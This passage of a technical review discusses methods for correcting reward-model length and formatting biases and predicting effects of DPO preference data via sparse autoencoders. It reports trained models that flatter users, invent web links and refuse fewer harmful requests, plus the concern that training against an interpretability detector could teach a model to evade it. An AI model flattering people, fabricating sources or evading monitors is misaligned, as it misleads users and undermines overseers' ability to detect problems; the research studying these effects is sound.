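The three-loss weights tended to be lower when the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, but the correlation was only −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the weights were almost unrelated to formatting, so the method seems to have mainly counteracted the effect of length.

Wang and colleagues tested whether length alone would have been enough by calculating weights from the difference in word count and training another model with them. Its accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard. It lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.5 for patterning in the same single-run comparison.

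However, the length rule was very aggressive. Under the published formula, a pair whose chosen answer has a length advantage one standard deviation above average gets a weight of about −1.5, so the researchers would swap its answers and give it one and a half times the usual weight. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the rule and that a gentler version might do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether patterning improves on a well-chosen length rule, which would take far less compute.

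### Reusing the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also trained three other models with the weights they had computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, without measuring any new susceptibilities.

| Model | Change on Hard, three-loss target | Change on Hard, fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 points | +8.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 points | +6.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 points | +1.9 points |

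The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the one that produced them. On Llama, the effect was so small relative to the variation between seeds that it could be close to zero. The weights seem to depend on something the Gemma models share, since weights that reflected only data quality should have helped Llama too. However, Llama's training settings also differed.

Transfer from a smaller model to a larger one matters because the measurements take a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires training another reward model. A developer might do the measurements on a small model and use the weights on a large one, but so far the evidence that this works comes from one family of models and a threefold increase in size.

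### How strong is the evidence?

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. The weights depend on the model's losses on the same prompts they later used to test it, so some of the gain could be specific to those prompts. RewardBench 2 is a partial check, but they consulted it when choosing the targets and the strength of the intervention. Computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half would have been more convincing.

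The intervention was also far too large for the linear theory. According to the equation, the three-loss weights should lower the average Hard loss by about 2. But a loss can't be negative, and a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69, so the loss probably couldn't fall that far. The researchers accept that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. The parentheses experiments also went well beyond small changes, and in one of them behaviour improved through an unintended mechanism. The researchers didn't report a separate check on the mechanism for the three-loss weights.

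### Editing the activations instead

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use a method that takes less compute and changes neither the training data nor the weights. It removes formatting signals from a reward model's activations while the model scores an answer. They had another language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting marks and one without. They then used existing sparse autoencoders to look for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They chose ten features from the first ten layers, set them to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining features.

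Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations instead of using sparse features, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, not far from guessing.

The best of the six results raised the Hard score by 10.3 points and lowered the Easy score by 5.5. This is almost the same as patterning achieved with the fifteen-loss target, and the method needed no retraining. When Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench answers to find the features, the gain on one model reached 13.2 points. That is a fairer comparison with patterning, which also used the benchmark, although the two methods were tested on different models.

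For a bias this simple, editing activations seems to achieve more for the effort. Patterning is easier to justify when nobody can write pairs of answers that isolate the bias, because it needs only a measurable loss. That advantage mattered little here, since RM-Bench had already isolated length and formatting.

Better data can have a much larger effect than either method. Wang and colleagues cite a Llama 3.1 8B reward model that scored 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard after training on 26 million curated pairs, about 350 times as many as they used. Patterning is more relevant to developers who can't collect that much data, or who still find a bias after collecting it.

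### Predicting the effects of a preference dataset

Reweighting data requires someone to have already noticed the bias. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find unwanted effects before training. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs to raise the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

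Their main dataset was Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 pairs, and their main model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to follow instructions. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on both answers in each pair and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups.
3. Group the pairs by the features active in either answer, ignoring which answer people chose. This gave 512 groups, each roughly corresponding to a topic.
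4. For each topic, measure whether a group of features is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.
5. Keep the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

Suppose a group has ten features, of which four are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer. The pair's score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the average score is 0.3 within a topic and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference is 0.25, and we expect DPO to strengthen those features on that topic. Subtracting the average elsewhere corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer. Step 3 ignores people's choices so that the grouping can't create the difference that step 4 is meant to detect.

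Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model with DPO and comparing how it answered Dolci prompts before and after. The predicted changes in feature groups explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from features of the prompt and is used to find effects specific to certain kinds of request, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of request made up only about 0.1% of the data.

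An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable. DPO is designed to make answers more like the chosen ones, the prompts came from the training dataset, and the same features were used for both prediction and measurement. This R² doesn't cover conversations unlike the training data, which is where the surprising behaviour appeared in the insecure code experiments.

Some of the specific predictions are more informative. The method found pairs in which people had chosen an answer that went along with a harmful request, often because the request was framed as fiction. As this would suggest, the trained model refused fewer harmful requests on separate safety tests. So did three other models, although the largest, with 70 billion parameters, used a different dataset.

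Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the work, describes several effects that developers would be unlikely to test for:

- The model flattered people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, though its scores on general tests of flattery barely changed.
- It gave more web links in answers about sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented.
- It became enthusiastic about writing a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

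Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas this method measures it. The high R² doesn't show that measuring is better, because a good reader of the dataset might have made many of the same predictions. But the method directs people to small groups of examples they could easily miss among 260,000.

### Correcting the effects

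Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent some of these effects. Their most consistent method for restoring refusals was reward shaping, which changes the reward r to

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. Across the four models, this increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks.

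They had less success with effects limited to particular prompts. Their best interventions reduced invented links, flattery about physics, the odd fan fiction and the ability to recognise benchmark questions, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction persisted after they filtered out examples that matched it. They found a larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, and suggest that DPO strengthened a behaviour the model had already learned at that stage.

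The formula also treats concepts as independent, which they often aren't. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji.

In another test, they planted unwanted traits in about 5% of the training data. One trait was mentioning goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its answers. Their interventions greatly reduced these mentions. But they had built the goblin detector from separate examples of the trait, so the experiment is better evidence that they can remove a known problem than that they can discover an unknown one.

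### Intentional design

Goodfire calls its broader programme "intentional design". In the Goodfire essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath describes the aim as using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, and he lists patterning among the inspirations.

The essay illustrates this with a text that solves simple mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at mathematics but also make it talk like a pirate. Researchers can estimate how the training step would affect each sparse autoencoder feature by comparing the feature's direction with the gradient. Ideally, they could then keep the improvement in mathematics and discard the pirate speech. McGrath reports that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns to produce the style in another way.

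In the longer term, a developer would describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and another AI model would decide what the model being trained should learn from each example. Current techniques are far from this. According to the essay, they can shape fairly simple behaviours, make a model learn or unlearn selected things, speed up generalisation and rewire small circuits. Its main early example is a project to reduce false statements, in which a probe that detects them supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In the later DPO experiments, which provide more detailed evidence, the researchers could predict more problems than they could fix.

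Training with interpretability tools could also make those tools less reliable. If developers reward a model for not triggering a detector, it may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. McGrath reports that this did not happen in the project on false statements. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, and it could still detect false statements in the trained version after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

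The DPO experiments give more reason for concern. When Bhalla and colleagues strengthened a refusal direction in the activations during training, that direction became less effective at controlling refusals in the finished model. Computing a new direction from the finished model only partly solved the problem. Applying the intervention to the rejected answers instead of the chosen ones worked better.

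McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing, where developers can use slower and more thorough methods. McGrath acknowledges that this is still hypothetical, and that the separation would be less useful if both sets of tools relied on the same assumptions about how models represent information.
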